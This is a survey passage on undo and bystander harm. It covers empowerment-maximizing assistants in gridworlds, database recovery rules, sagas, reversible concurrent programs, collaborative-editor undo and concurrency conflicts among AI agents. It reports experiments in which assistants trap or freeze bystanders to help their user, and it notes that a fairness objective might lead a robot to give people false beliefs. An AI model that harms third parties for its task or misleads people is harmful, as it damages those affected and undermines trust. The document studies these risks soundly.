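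A person can have a lot of influence and still be unable to get what they want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare two assistants for a person with four possible goals and three steps to act. One assistant blocks the goals and enables seven switches unrelated to them. At each step the person can flip a switch or do nothing, so there are 8³ = 512 possible courses of events, or 9 bits of empowerment. The other assistant disables the switches and makes every goal attainable. The person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or reach none, which gives 13 courses of events, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment therefore enables the switches, and the person can't reach any goal.

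### What counts as disempowering a bystander

Myers and colleagues point out that a designer has to decide whom to empower, but their experiments include only one person. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) added a second person, whom the assistant doesn't serve. Their 2026 revision, retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, includes a formal definition and a larger experiment.

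The definition compares the assistant with a *reference assistant*. Let J_B(π) be the bystander's expected empowerment, added up over time, when the assistant follows policy π. The loss to the bystander is

D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π)

and the assistant disempowers the bystander if D_B is above 0. The definition doesn't mention the assistant's motives. An assistant that blocks a corridor to help its user isn't committing *interference* in the earlier sense, because it acts for the sake of its task, but the bystander's loss counts all the same.

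A theorem in the revised paper gives conditions under which such losses are certain. A *trade-off action* raises the user's empowerment by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B, compared with an alternative. Let η be how much more often the assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does, added up over time. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from all the other differences between the two assistants. Then

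D_B ≥ η · δ_B − ε

so the assistant disempowers the bystander whenever η · δ_B is larger than ε. The proof splits the difference between the assistants into two parts. The extra trade-off actions cost the bystander at least η · δ_B, and everything else gives back at most ε. If the assistant blocks the bystander three more times than the reference does, at a cost of 0.5 bits each time, and its other actions give back at most 1 bit, the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits.

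The main example is closing a bottleneck, such as pushing a box into the only corridor. The bystander can then reach only some of the places they could have reached with the corridor open. Closing the bottleneck is a trade-off action if it also helps the user.

The theorem assumes that the assistant takes these actions more often than the reference does, so it is mostly bookkeeping. The user's gain, δ_U, doesn't appear in the bound, but it matters because it gives the assistant a reason to take the action. We would need experiments to find out how often real assistants face such choices and what they do then.

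### Disempower-Grid

Yang and colleagues built a set of gridworlds called Disempower-Grid, with a user, a bystander, an assistant and some boxes that only the assistant can move. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal. One person's success doesn't reduce the other's reward, and the two can stand on the same goal square, but they can't walk through each other.

The original paper used four hand-designed grids and four measures of the user's options: empowerment, the substitute from Du and colleagues, and two from Franzmeyer and colleagues. With every measure, the assistant disempowered the bystander in every grid. The harm came about in four ways:

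- An assistant that could push and pull boxes next to it pushed one into a hallway and shut the bystander in. Stepping aside would have helped the user just as much.
- An assistant that could only push also disempowered the bystander, and couldn't pull a box back afterwards.
- An assistant with no body, which could move any box on the grid, disempowered the bystander by rearranging boxes from a distance.
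- An assistant that could also freeze the bystander for four steps learned to do so more and more often.

In the first grid, the assistant could have undone the harm at any time by pulling the box back, so the earlier state stayed fully reachable for it. It never did, because its reward gave it no reason to, and the bystander, who couldn't move the box, remained stuck. Freezing is even easier to reverse because it wears off by itself, but the bystander doesn't get the lost time back.

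In the revised paper, Yang and colleagues tested whether this happened only in hand-designed grids. They generated 100 layouts of 5×5 squares for each of four levels of assistant capability and trained assistants with two objectives. One rewarded the assistant for the user's empowerment, and the other, goal inference, rewarded it when the user was likely to reach their goal. Across both objectives and all four levels, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of layouts.

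With the empowerment objective, the rate stayed between 27% and 56%. The 96% rate came from assistants that had the goal objective and could freeze the bystander. These assistants had information about what the user wanted, so knowing the user's goal better doesn't by itself protect anyone else.

### Why freezing mattered for one objective and not the other

The likely explanation is what each objective rewards. An assistant whose objective is to get the user to a particular square benefits from anything that clears the route. The bystander is walking to their own goal and may get in the way, so freezing them at the right moment can save the user a detour. The assistant incurs no penalty for this because its objective doesn't include the bystander's reward.

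The empowerment assistant's objective measures only how much the user's next move affects where the user will be three steps later, so a bystander on the other side of the grid doesn't change it. Freezing a nearby bystander can even reduce the user's empowerment, since a frozen person is an obstacle that won't move. In the hand-designed grid, freezing coincided with higher empowerment for the user, so the incentive exists in some layouts, but it apparently isn't common enough to raise the rate across random ones.

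When an assistant freezes someone, the measured harm is as large as it can be. A person frozen for four steps has only one possible position three steps later, so their options measure 0 bits.

More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. In the hand-designed grids, the assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less than the one that could also pull them, yet harmed the bystander about as much. A new ability can add ways to hurt the bystander, but also ways to help the user without hurting anyone. An assistant that can move any box may have a harmless one to move, and if it has no body, it can't block a corridor by standing in it. The harm depends on which abilities the objective rewards and on where the walls are.

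### How far the rates can be trusted

These tests compare the trained assistant with one that acts at random, rather than with no assistant. Suppose a bystander has 2 bits when alone, 2.4 with a random assistant that happens to knock boxes out of the way, and 2.2 with the trained assistant. The definition counts this as disempowerment, even though the bystander is better off than when alone. The definition can also miss harm, because a trained assistant that does slightly less damage to the bystander than the random one counts as harmless.

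This also makes it harder to compare levels of capability. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes freeze them, which lowers the baseline for the trained one. That could partly explain why the rate didn't rise for the empowerment assistants. Comparing every assistant with one that does nothing would help settle the question.

The method of measuring empowerment is also rough. The program tries each first action, then moves everyone at random for the remaining steps and records where the person ends up. Someone in a long corridor who can step left, step right or stay put can reach seven squares in three steps, so their empowerment is 2.81 bits. The program's estimate is only 0.33 bits, because two random steps hide most of the effect of the first. The program also moves people at random, whereas the people in the grids walk straight towards their goals.

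A three-step horizon is too short to capture the effect of a box that closes an exit four steps away. This limitation is modest on a 5×5 grid but would be serious in a hospital. Yang and colleagues also count only the person's position, which makes some serious losses look trivial. If a bystander can reach 12 squares and the assistant puts a box on one of them, even an exact calculation shows a loss of only log₂(12/11) ≈ 0.13 bits, although that square may have been the bystander's goal. Multi-agent empowerment need not be limited to position. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count.

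The layouts make harm easier to find. The program that generates them starts the user in a spot where boxes can trap them and places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path, so the user starts with little to lose and the bystander with little to gain. This is a fair way to test whether an assistant will sacrifice one person for another, but the percentages don't predict how often that would happen in a home.

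Finally, the bystanders follow a standard path-finding program and never learn from what the assistant does. A real patient who had been shut in twice might complain to the nurse, leave the room earlier or prop the door open. This could reduce the harm, or lead to a struggle in which the patient's precautions get in the nurse's way. The experiment can't show which, because the assistant trains against people whose habits stay the same.

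Some bystanders, however, have no chance to adapt. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review, finds that assistants based on language models come to involve other people through shared use, connected resources, sensing and delegated interaction. An affected person may never interact with the assistant. Someone whose messages end up in a colleague's assistant, for example, may not know there is anything to respond to.

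### Counting the bystander too

An obvious remedy is *joint empowerment*, in which the assistant maximizes the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested it on 110 versions of a single floor plan that differed only in where the key and the goal were. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The four exceptions all had the goal in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box that would have blocked it.

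In those 106 layouts, the joint assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. Compared with the user-only assistant, it raised the bystander's reward but lowered the user's. In one example layout, both people still did better than with a random assistant, so the user lost only some of the help. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this makes the assistant worse, since a hospital might prefer one that helps the nurse a little less and doesn't trap patients.

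The remedy also requires knowing what each bystander can do, which becomes harder as more people come and go. The plain sum gives everyone's bits equal weight. A designer could choose other weights, as with the caring coefficients, but no fixed weight always protects a person's last choice. Suppose the user and the bystander each have two options, or 1 bit. By blocking a corridor, the assistant can give the user 16 options, or 4 bits, and leave the bystander with one, or 0 bits. The sum rises from 2 to 4, so the assistant blocks the corridor. Counting the bystander's bits more than three times as heavily would prevent this. But if blocking the corridor gave the user 1,024 options, or 10 bits, the weight would have to be above nine.

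Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, combine people's power in a way that avoids this. They don't use empowerment itself. They score how likely a person is to attain each of many possible goals, taking their mistakes into account, and convert the result to bits, so that someone who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits. The combined power of several people is then

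P = −log₂ Σ over people h of 2^(−ξ · I_h)

where I_h is the power of person h in bits and ξ is a number above 0 that sets how strongly the formula protects those with the least. A person with a great deal of power contributes almost nothing to the sum, so making them even more powerful barely changes P.

| Choice | User | Bystander | Sum of bits | P with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the corridor open | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 | 0 |
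| Block it | 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 | −0.09 |

With ξ = 1, the assistant leaves the corridor open no matter how many options the user would gain from blocking it. The protection weakens when more people benefit. If blocking the corridor took three users from 1 bit to 4 each, P would rise from −1 to about −0.25, and the assistant would block it. Setting ξ to 2 would prevent that. In general, Heitzig and Potham proved that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to k people who each start with 1 bit can make up for taking another person's last bit. The designer still has to choose ξ, and so decides how many people's gains can outweigh one person's last bit.

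The formula also gives the user no priority. One of its axioms is anonymity, which means that P depends on how much power people have, not on who they are. An assistant that followed the formula would give as much weight to a stranger in the corridor as to the nurse it was bought to help. That may suit a public service, but someone who depends on a robot to get out of bed could reasonably expect priority.

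Heitzig and Potham partly account for people who adapt. Their model of human behaviour can include how people respond to what the robot has done so far, such as a patient propping the door open after being shut in. But they haven't yet tested the objective in experiments, and they don't study how people affect one another's power. They also expect that a robot with this objective might give people false beliefs about each other if correct beliefs would make it harder for those people to attain their goals. For example, it might let two neighbours each believe that the other will keep the shared corridor clear, because both will then keep it clear themselves.

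## Databases, concurrent programs and shared documents: exact rules for undoing among others

The designer of a hospital robot has to guess what a patient wants and how the patient will respond. Designers have less to guess when the other agents are programs. A computer system can record which programs used a change before someone undid it, and computer scientists have exact rules for what must happen to those programs next.

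### A loan based on money that never arrived

Suppose Ben has 20 in his bank account and Ann sends him 100. Ann's transfer is a *transaction*, a group of database steps that must either all take effect or have no effect. A transaction ends by *committing*, which makes its changes permanent, or by *aborting*, which removes them. The transfer raises Ben's balance to 120. Before it commits, a second transaction reads that balance, which is above the 100 required for a loan, approves the loan and commits. Then the transfer aborts because Ann doesn't have enough money in her account. Ben's balance returns to 20, but he has a loan he didn't qualify for.

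Looking only at the balance, the undo was perfect. The harm came from the order of the steps, which database researchers call a *schedule* and write like this:

w₁(x) r₂(x) c₂ a₁

In one schedule, transaction 1 writes the balance x, transaction 2 reads it and commits, and then transaction 1 aborts. Lecture slides from the Technical University of Munich use this schedule to show that *serializability*, a common test, isn't enough. A schedule is serializable if its committed transactions could have run one at a time with the same result. This schedule passes because the test covers only committed transactions, and transaction 1 aborted.

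The slides therefore add a second condition. A schedule is *recoverable* if, whenever transaction i reads something that transaction j wrote and i commits, j commits first:

cⱼ < cᵢ

Under this rule, the credit check may still read the balance of 120, but it can't commit until the transfer commits. If the transfer aborts, the credit check must abort too, and Ben gets no loan.

Other transactions may by then have read what the credit check wrote. In an example from UNSW's lecture notes *Schedule Properties*, one transaction writes X, a second reads X and writes Y, and a third reads Y and writes Z. If the first aborts, the other two must abort as well, even though the third never touched X. This is called a *cascading abort*. The University of Washington's *Avoiding Cascading Aborts* gives two reasons to prevent it: the bookkeeping is complex, and nobody can control how many transactions it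 will reach.

The remedy is to let transactions read only committed data, which databases usually enforce with locks. In *strict two-phase locking*, a transaction locks whatever it changes until it commits or aborts. Other transactions, such as the credit check, can't read Ben's balance until then, which keeps the transaction that changed it easy to undo.

Suppose the transfer takes 10 seconds. The credit check arrives after 1 second and needs 4 seconds of work.

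| Rule | Loan decision if the transfer commits | Loan decision if the transfer aborts |
|---|---|---|
| None | After 5 seconds | After 5 seconds, and wrong |
| Recoverable schedule | After 10 seconds | After 14 seconds, with one wasted run |
| Locking | After 14 seconds | After 14 seconds |

Locking never gives a faster answer here than the recoverable schedule does. It avoids the wasted run and the bookkeeping, but it makes the credit check wait every time to guard against an abort that may be rare. Locking can also waste work. If Ann pays Ben while Ben pays Ann, each payment may lock its sender's account and then wait for the other account. Neither payment can continue, so the database has to abort one of them.

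A lock is still milder than the restraint the agent in the restaurant imposed on the diner, because it covers only the data the transaction uses and ends when the transaction does. After that, the database can no longer abort the transaction, and anyone who wants the money back has to arrange a new payment.

### Cash that the machine has already paid out

Aborting works because the database controls everything the transaction changed. Undoing the work of programs that exchange messages is harder. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes how a group of such programs can recover from a crash. Each program saves its state from time to time as a *checkpoint* and restarts from one after a crash.

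If a program restarts from a point before it sent a message, the receiver has to go back to a point before it received that message. Otherwise the receiver would have a message that nobody had sent. A program can therefore lose work because another program failed.

In the worst case, one program's crash undoes all the work of every program involved. Suppose two programs take turns sending each other messages, and each saves a checkpoint right after receiving a message and before replying. One of them crashes just after its latest reply has arrived. It restarts from a checkpoint at which it hadn't yet sent that reply, so its partner must return to a checkpoint from before the reply arrived. But at that checkpoint the partner hadn't yet sent its own last message, which the crashed program's checkpoint records as received. The crashed program has to go back further, then its partner does, and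 so on until both are at the beginning, however many checkpoints they saved. Programs can avoid this *domino effect* by coordinating when they save.

Elnozahy and colleagues require only that the programs be restored to a *consistent* state, one that could have occurred in a run without failures, even if it never actually occurred. A message may still be in transit, for example, but every message recorded as received must also be recorded as sent. This standard is looser than requiring one particular earlier state to be reachable, and it suits a group of programs better because what matters is that their records agree.

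Printers, cash machines and people can't go back to a checkpoint. Suppose a bank's system deducts 100 from an account, sends a cash machine the order to pay it out, and then crashes. If the system restarts from a checkpoint taken before the deduction, the customer has both the cash and the full balance. So before the machine pays, the system must ensure that it can recover the state from which it sent the order, whatever fails later. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the *output commit problem*. The usual solution is to delay the output until the records needed for recovery are on disk, so the customer waits a little longer for the money.

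Once the cash is out, the system may still restart from an older checkpoint, but only if it can then repeat its steps up to the payment. It therefore logs every event that it couldn't otherwise predict, such as an incoming message or a customer's keypress. In *pessimistic logging*, a program waits for each record to reach the disk before anyone else can see the effects. In *optimistic logging*, it carries on and saves the records later. This is faster, but a crash before they are saved can leave other programs with messages that the restarted program can't reproduce, and those programs then have to roll back too.

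Holding output back until a record of it is safely on disk protects against crashes but not against mistakes, such as a bank sending money to the wrong person. An email program that waits 30 seconds before sending, so that the writer can reconsider, applies the same idea to mistakes. In both cases, the sender can still undo the action during the delay, but someone else has to wait.

### Booking a holiday in steps

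Some tasks take too long for others to wait. Suppose a program books a rental car, a flight and a hotel for a customer, and the hotel takes two days to answer. If the program did all this in one transaction that held its locks until the end, the last seat on the flight could stay locked for two days. Priya, who also wants the seat, couldn't find out whether it was free.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such long transactions. A *saga* is a sequence of smaller transactions, each of which commits by itself, and other transactions can run in between. If a later step fails, the database runs *compensating transactions* to make up for the steps that have already committed. The seat is then locked for only a moment. But everyone can see that the flight is full, although the program may still cancel the booking.

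Priya sees this and takes a train, which costs her 60 more than the flight. The program has also emailed Ben, who is travelling with the customer, and he has booked a week off work. After two days, the hotel turns out to be full. The program then compensates for each of its steps in reverse order.

| Completed step | Compensating step | What it restores | What it doesn't restore |
|---|---|---|---|
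| Rent a car for 90 | Cancel the rental | The car and the 90 | Bookings by people who found no car and went elsewhere |
| Book a flight for 200 | Cancel it for a fee of 30 | The seat and 170 | The fee, and Priya's 60 |
| Email Ben that the trip is on | Email him that it is off | His correct belief, if he reads it | His week off, unless his employer agrees to change it |

The engineering blog post *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* points out that even the database need not return to its original state. The second email to Ben, for example, adds a message instead of removing one. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* treats compensation as a range, with ordinary undo at one end and repairs made for a particular application at the other.

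None of the compensating steps helps Priya. Under the rule for recoverable schedules, the database would have recorded that she read "full" from an unfinished transaction, and she couldn't have finalized her plans until the booking was certain. The saga let her act at once, but a saga doesn't track who saw its intermediate states. It compensates for its own actions and leaves out how others reacted, as Turner's turn-by-turn rule did with the pushed vase.

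The order of the steps affects how much there is to compensate for. If the hotel is full one time in ten, booking the flight first costs the customer an average of 3 in cancellation fees. Asking the hotel first avoids the fee, and Priya never sees a seat disappear and come back, but the seat may be gone by the time the hotel answers. Designers also have to make sure the compensating steps work, since an airline that refuses the cancellation leaves the customer with a flight but no hotel room.

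### Undoing in the order of dependence

A saga undoes its steps without regard to what others have built on them. Danos and Krivine (2004) took the opposite approach in *Reversible Communicating Systems*, which describes programs that run at the same time and can each go backwards. A program may take back a step only if this leads to a past that is equivalent in terms of cause and effect. *A Modular Formalization of Reversibility for Concurrent Models and Languages* (2016) says more simply that a program can undo an action once everything that depended on it has been undone. This is *causal-consistent reversibility*, the standard notion of reversibility for concurrent programs.

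Suppose programs A, B and C are running side by side and take four steps:

| Step, in order of time | Later steps that depend on it |
|---|---|
| 1. A calculates a price | 2 and 4 |
| 2. A sends the price to B | 4 |
| 3. C sorts a list | None |
| 4. B adds tax to the price | None |

To take back the message in step 2, the programs must first undo step 4, because B used the price. They can leave step 3 alone. Undoing in strict reverse order would remove steps 4, 3 and 2, and C would lose its sorted list unnecessarily.

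To undo everything, the programs must undo steps 4, 2 and 1 in that order, but they can undo step 3 at any point. Strict reverse order is therefore only one of four valid orders. *A Theory of Reversibility for Erlang* (2018) finds the same freedom in programs written in Erlang, a language for programs that communicate by messages. *Fine-grained Causal Reversibility for Asynchronous Channel-based Programming* (2026) extends the rule to redoing, so a program can redo undone steps only in an order that respects the same dependencies.

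A can't take the message back alone. Danos and Krivine treat going backwards as a form of synchronization, just like going forwards, so B has to take part in undoing any exchange it took part in. This is closer to consent than anything in a database, where aborting the transfer can force the credit check to abort too.

Now suppose B sends the taxed price to C, and C prints it. C can't undo the printing, so by the rule B can't undo the tax and A can't undo the price. If each step of a program depends on the program's earlier steps, as is usual in these models, C can't undo its sorting either, and every step before the printing has become irreversible. *Enabling Replications and Contexts in Reversible Concurrent Calculus* (2021) lists four assumptions that guarantee causal consistency. The first, that any step can be undone, doesn't hold for printing. The programs can still compensate, for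 instance by printing a correction.

Once someone has run cables to the desk, this rule lets the robot move it back only if the cables' owner removes them first. But rewarding the robot for keeping its actions undoable in this sense would give it a reason to keep people away from the desk, because its actions are easiest to undo if nobody builds on them. Program A could likewise keep its price undoable by never telling B what it was, much as Turner's machine might keep its cancer cure secret.

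*Transition Systems from Causal Reversible Bundle Event Structures* (2026) describes the rule as a natural fit for error recovery because it returns the system to a consistent state. *Reversible Communicating Processes* (2016) distinguishes recovery after a crash, which should look as if nothing had gone wrong, from deliberate reversal, where a program goes back and uses information from the failed attempt to try something else. For example, a program that finds one supplier out of stock can return to the point where it chose a supplier, but it should keep a record of which one to avoid.

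### My last change, or the last change?

People who edit a document together have the same problem as these programs, but they expect a single button to solve it. Suppose Ann changes one paragraph, Ben changes another, and Ann then presses undo. *Global undo* removes Ben's change because it was the most recent, while *local undo* removes Ann's.

Prakash and Knister tried both in DistEdit, a toolkit for building shared text editors (*A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*, 1994). Global undo often confused people. Ann may not know what Ben has just done on another page, so she can't predict what the button will remove. If they both type at the same moment, it isn't clear which change came last.

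Local undo is harder to build because later edits shift the text. Suppose the text is "abcd". Ann inserts an x at position 4, and Ben then inserts a y at position 1, which gives "yabcxd". If the editor undid Ann's insertion by deleting position 4, it would remove the c. Prakash and Knister's method moves Ann's operation past each later one in the history, adjusting the insertion position each time, and then does the opposite of the adjusted operation, which here deletes the x at position 5.

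Their aim is to leave the document as it would be if Ann had never made her change but everyone else had still made theirs. Like Turner's fixed-options rule, this works only while the change doesn't affect what others can do. If Ann draws a circle and Ben resizes it, Ben couldn't have made his change without hers. The editor treats this as a *conflict* and won't undo Ann's change unless someone also undoes Ben's.

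An editor that ignores conflicts can produce results that nobody chose. In Prakash and Knister's example, a circle has radius 6. One operation doubles the radius to 12, and a later one sets it to 4. If the editor undoes the doubling first by halving the current radius, the circle gets radius 2, which it never had. Undoing the later operation next sets the radius to 12 instead of the original 6. If the editor undoes the later operation first and then the doubling, the radius returns to 6.

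Counting too many changes as conflicts can also block undo. At first, DistEdit counted changes to neighbouring characters as conflicts. If one person deleted a passage one character at a time and someone else then typed next to the gap, the first person couldn't get any of the passage back, because each deletion also conflicted with the next. Prakash and Knister tried dropping these conflicts, but then undoing two deletions could restore "abcd" as "acbd". They solved this by storing a more exact location with each operation.

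Some dependencies don't appear in the document. Suppose Ann rewrites the abstract of a paper, and Ben reads it and changes the conclusion to match. If Ann then undoes her rewrite, Ben's conclusion no longer fits. Prakash and Knister let the designer decide whether this is a conflict, but they support a principle that Abowd and Dix proposed: an editor shouldn't refuse to undo something that the user could change back by ordinary typing. This is sensible for an editor, because refusing would only make Ann do the same thing by hand. As a result, though, the editor protects Ben's changes to Ann's circle but not the conclusion he based on her abstract.

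When a conflict remains, the editor can offer to undo the other person's changes too, or it can tell the user about the conflict and move on to the user's next older change. DistEdit does the latter. Prakash and Knister found this acceptable in practice, partly because people usually work on different parts of a document.

Most current software uses local undo, but without this protection. Stewen and Kleppmann (2024), in *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers*, tested six applications by having two users change the same thing, such as the colour of a rectangle or the value of a spreadsheet cell. Suppose the rectangle is black, Ann makes it red, Ben makes it green, and Ann presses undo.

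| Kind of undo | Where it is used | Colour afterwards | What happens to Ben's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | DistEdit, as an option | Red | Lost |
| Local | Google Sheets and Slides, Excel and PowerPoint Online, Figma | Black | Lost |
| Blocked | Miro | Green | Kept |

Ann's local undo restores the colour from before her last change, so it also removes every later change, including Ben's. If she presses redo straight away, the rectangle turns green again. Stewen and Kleppmann want this to work because people often go back to look at an older version and then return. But if Ben presses undo, the same rules restore red, the colour from before he made the rectangle green, so he has to choose green again by hand.

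Stewen and Kleppmann defend local undo by arguing that users can be expected to know only about their own changes. This is a good argument against global undo, but it also means that Ann may not know she is erasing Ben's work. Miro avoids this by blocking her undo, though she can still recolour the rectangle. By contrast, *Scalable XML Collaborative Editing with Undo* (2010) lets any user undo any operation, including other users'.

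### Who waits, who loses work and who must agree

| Rule | Who waits | Who loses work after an undo | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable schedule | Readers, before they commit | Everyone who read the change, directly or through others | Nobody |
| Locking | Anyone who needs the locked data | Only the transaction that aborts | Nobody |
| Held output | Whoever is to receive the output | Programs that relied on messages the crashed one can't reproduce | Nobody |
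| Saga | Nobody, apart from brief locks | Anyone who acted on a step that the saga later cancels | Whoever has to accept the cancellation |
| Causal-consistent undo | Whoever wants to undo | Everyone whose work depended on the step | Every program that took part in the exchange |
| Local undo in most current software | Nobody | Anyone who later changed the same thing | Nobody |
| Undo that stops at a conflict | Whoever wants to undo | Nobody | Whoever made the later change |

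A database can abort a program without asking anyone because it can run the program again. But Ben may not want to redo an afternoon's work, and if Ann erases it twice, he may start keeping a private copy. Prakash and Knister found one setting in which people could sensibly undo each other's work. In DistEdit's "lockstep" mode, everyone looks at the same part of the document and only one person at a time may edit. That person may also undo for the whole group. The others have to wait their turn, but they can see what is about to disappear and object before it does.

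## AI agents working on the same files and servers

A database transaction usually takes milliseconds, so making one wait or restart wastes little time, but an AI agent's task can take minutes or hours. Each agent uses a language model to read files, run commands and choose what to do next. By 2026, teams of agents were working on the same code and servers. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor run several agents at once, and Kimi Agent Swarm coordinates up to a hundred on one job. People often use the same systems while the agents change them.

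Agents that share files can conflict because a file may change after one agent reads it and before that agent finishes writing. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model may think for seconds or minutes about what it has read, whereas changing a file takes milliseconds. In their example, one agent reads a file containing a function called f_A and starts writing code that uses it. Meanwhile, a second agent renames the function to func_A. Both agents do their own jobs correctly, but the first agent's code calls a function that no longer exists.

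Suppose other agents change a file at random times, once every ten minutes on average. If an agent thinks for two minutes after reading the file, the probability that someone changes it in the meantime is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. For a program that takes 10 milliseconds, the probability is less than 2 in 100,000.

### Two correct agents and a wrong result

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a conflict of this kind on a live cluster, a group of servers that run programs together. A faulty update had left three services running a bad *image*, the packaged program that a service runs. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a *canary* for geo, one of the three services. The canary was a trial copy that would later receive a small share of real traffic.

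| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4.5 seconds | A lists the services | A plans to repair three |
| 4.5 seconds | B looks up geo's image | B plans to copy the bad image |
| 6.1 seconds | B creates the canary | The canary has the bad image |
| 8.2 seconds | A repairs the three services | geo is fixed, but the canary isn't |

Both agents reported success. A's last check listed the canary, but A considered it outside its task. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied a good image. If B had finished first, A would have found four bad images instead of three. Neither order produces the result that occurred, so the run wasn't serializable. Nobody would have noticed until the canary started receiving traffic.

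Giving each agent its own things to change doesn't prevent this, because A changed only existing services and B only created a new one. Giving each agent a separate copy and merging the copies later can work for code, but nobody can copy a live cluster this way.

The older database methods also suit agents poorly. With locks, one agent may wait minutes while another thinks, and agents read so widely that they lock much of the system. *Optimistic* methods let every agent proceed, then discard and rerun any work based on something that has since changed, which can mean repeating an agent's whole task. These methods also keep changes in a private buffer until the end, but a command to a live cluster takes effect immediately.

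### Sending a notice instead of stopping the agent

CoAgent makes use of the model's ability to judge whether a change matters to its task. The system puts the agents in a fixed order when they start, and the final result should be the same as if they had run one at a time in that order. It follows three rules:

- An agent that reads something gets the version it would see at its place in the order, as far as the earlier agents have got.
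- If an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the system sends the later agent a notice. That agent decides whether the change matters and redoes only the work that depended on it.
- If an agent's change arrives after a later agent has changed the same thing, the system undoes the later change if necessary and applies both in the right order.

In the canary example, A comes before B. When A repaired geo, B received a notice, checked the image again and corrected the canary with a single command. B finished the correction 6.4 seconds after A's repair and kept the rest of its work.

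Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones, because otherwise the agents might never finish. Suppose x and y are both 16. One agent has to set x to half of y, and the other y to half of x. If they act at the same time, both numbers become 8. If each then hears about the other's change and tries again, both become 4, then 2, and so on. With a fixed order, the first agent leaves x at 8, and only the second tries again, which sets y to 4.

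Each tool that changes something first saves whatever it would need to reverse the change. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first copies the contents. The system discards this saved data when the agent commits. Sending an email or making a payment can't be reversed, so an agent must wait to do either until every agent before it has committed.

Lyu and colleagues tested the system on ten pairs of tasks they had designed to conflict, running each pair ten times. The next table gives the times for the canary pair.

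| Method | Seconds | Canary's final image |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 | Good |
| No coordination | 31.8 | Bad |
| Locks | 53.1 | Good |
| Discard and rerun | 63.7 | Good |
| CoAgent | 32.8 | Good |

Across all ten pairs, agents without coordination got an acceptable result in 13% of runs. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running one agent at a time, used 15% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) and was correct about 5% less often. Locks saved almost no time because the agents deadlocked 0.81 times per run on average. Discarding and rerunning was slower than running one agent at a time and used 83% more tokens.

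CoAgent's lower accuracy came from five runs out of a hundred in which an agent received a notice and misjudged whether it mattered. Unlike a database's guarantee, CoAgent's guarantee of a correct result therefore depends on the model's judgement. The tests also involved only two agents at a time and tasks chosen to conflict, so they don't indicate how often such conflicts occur in ordinary work.

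The guarantee also requires every change to go through CoAgent's tools. An engineer who changes the cluster by hand isn't included in the order and receives no notices. The guarantee doesn't cover customers either. CoAgent answers some database queries by temporarily undoing later agents' changes to the live data, so a customer who loads a page at that moment could see the old data and act on it.

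### How much should the model have to judge?

Yang, Li and colleagues are more cautious about relying on the model. They argue that an agent needs to be far more sophisticated to reason about conflicts than to work in a system that handles them in the background. They don't propose a single method, but they cite evidence that isolation helps. In one study, coding agents with separate copies of the code scored 63.3%. Those without scored 55.5%, slightly worse than a single agent, which scored 57.2%.

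*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to show that programs can detect four kinds of conflict exactly, assuming a model always gives the same output for the same input. In one, an agent acts on information that has changed since the agent read it. For example, an agent reads that a trip is on 14 June, the user moves the trip to 21 June, and the agent then books the 14th. In another, agents build on a result that its author later withdraws. Khan's system prevented this second kind in all 120 live sessions in which a supervising agent withdrew a plan, but it can't remove an email that someone has already received.

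Khan also reproduced a conflict in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance, where one update silently overwrote another. This is evidence that the problem also occurs outside tasks that researchers designed to cause it.

The two studies differ on how much overhead the older methods add. In Khan's tests, a strict version of discarding and rerunning added about 8% to token use in one type of task and made no clear difference in the others. Locks increased token use by a factor of up to 2.3. The results probably differ because Khan discards a single step of reading, thinking and writing, while Lyu and colleagues discard a whole task. Smaller units reduce the work repeated in a retry, but they don't protect a plan that depends on something the agent read ten steps earlier.

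### Labels for what an agent can undo

Several research groups now classify an agent's actions by how far they can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes.

| Class | What can be done afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing needs undoing | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, then deleting it |
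| Compensable | Another action makes the result acceptable | Sending an email, then a correction |
| Irreversible | Nothing, or nothing affordable | Completing a payment |

The first name, "idempotent", is a little misleading because it usually means that repeating an action has no further effect. Overwriting a setting is idempotent in that sense, even though the first overwrite changes the system.

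Zhai and colleagues also define a task's *reversibility ratio* as the share of tools in the first two classes. If 9 of 12 tools are in those classes, the ratio is 0.75, and they infer that on average at least a quarter of the agent's actions will be hard or impossible to undo. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often, but an agent with a payment tool, for example, may never make a payment.

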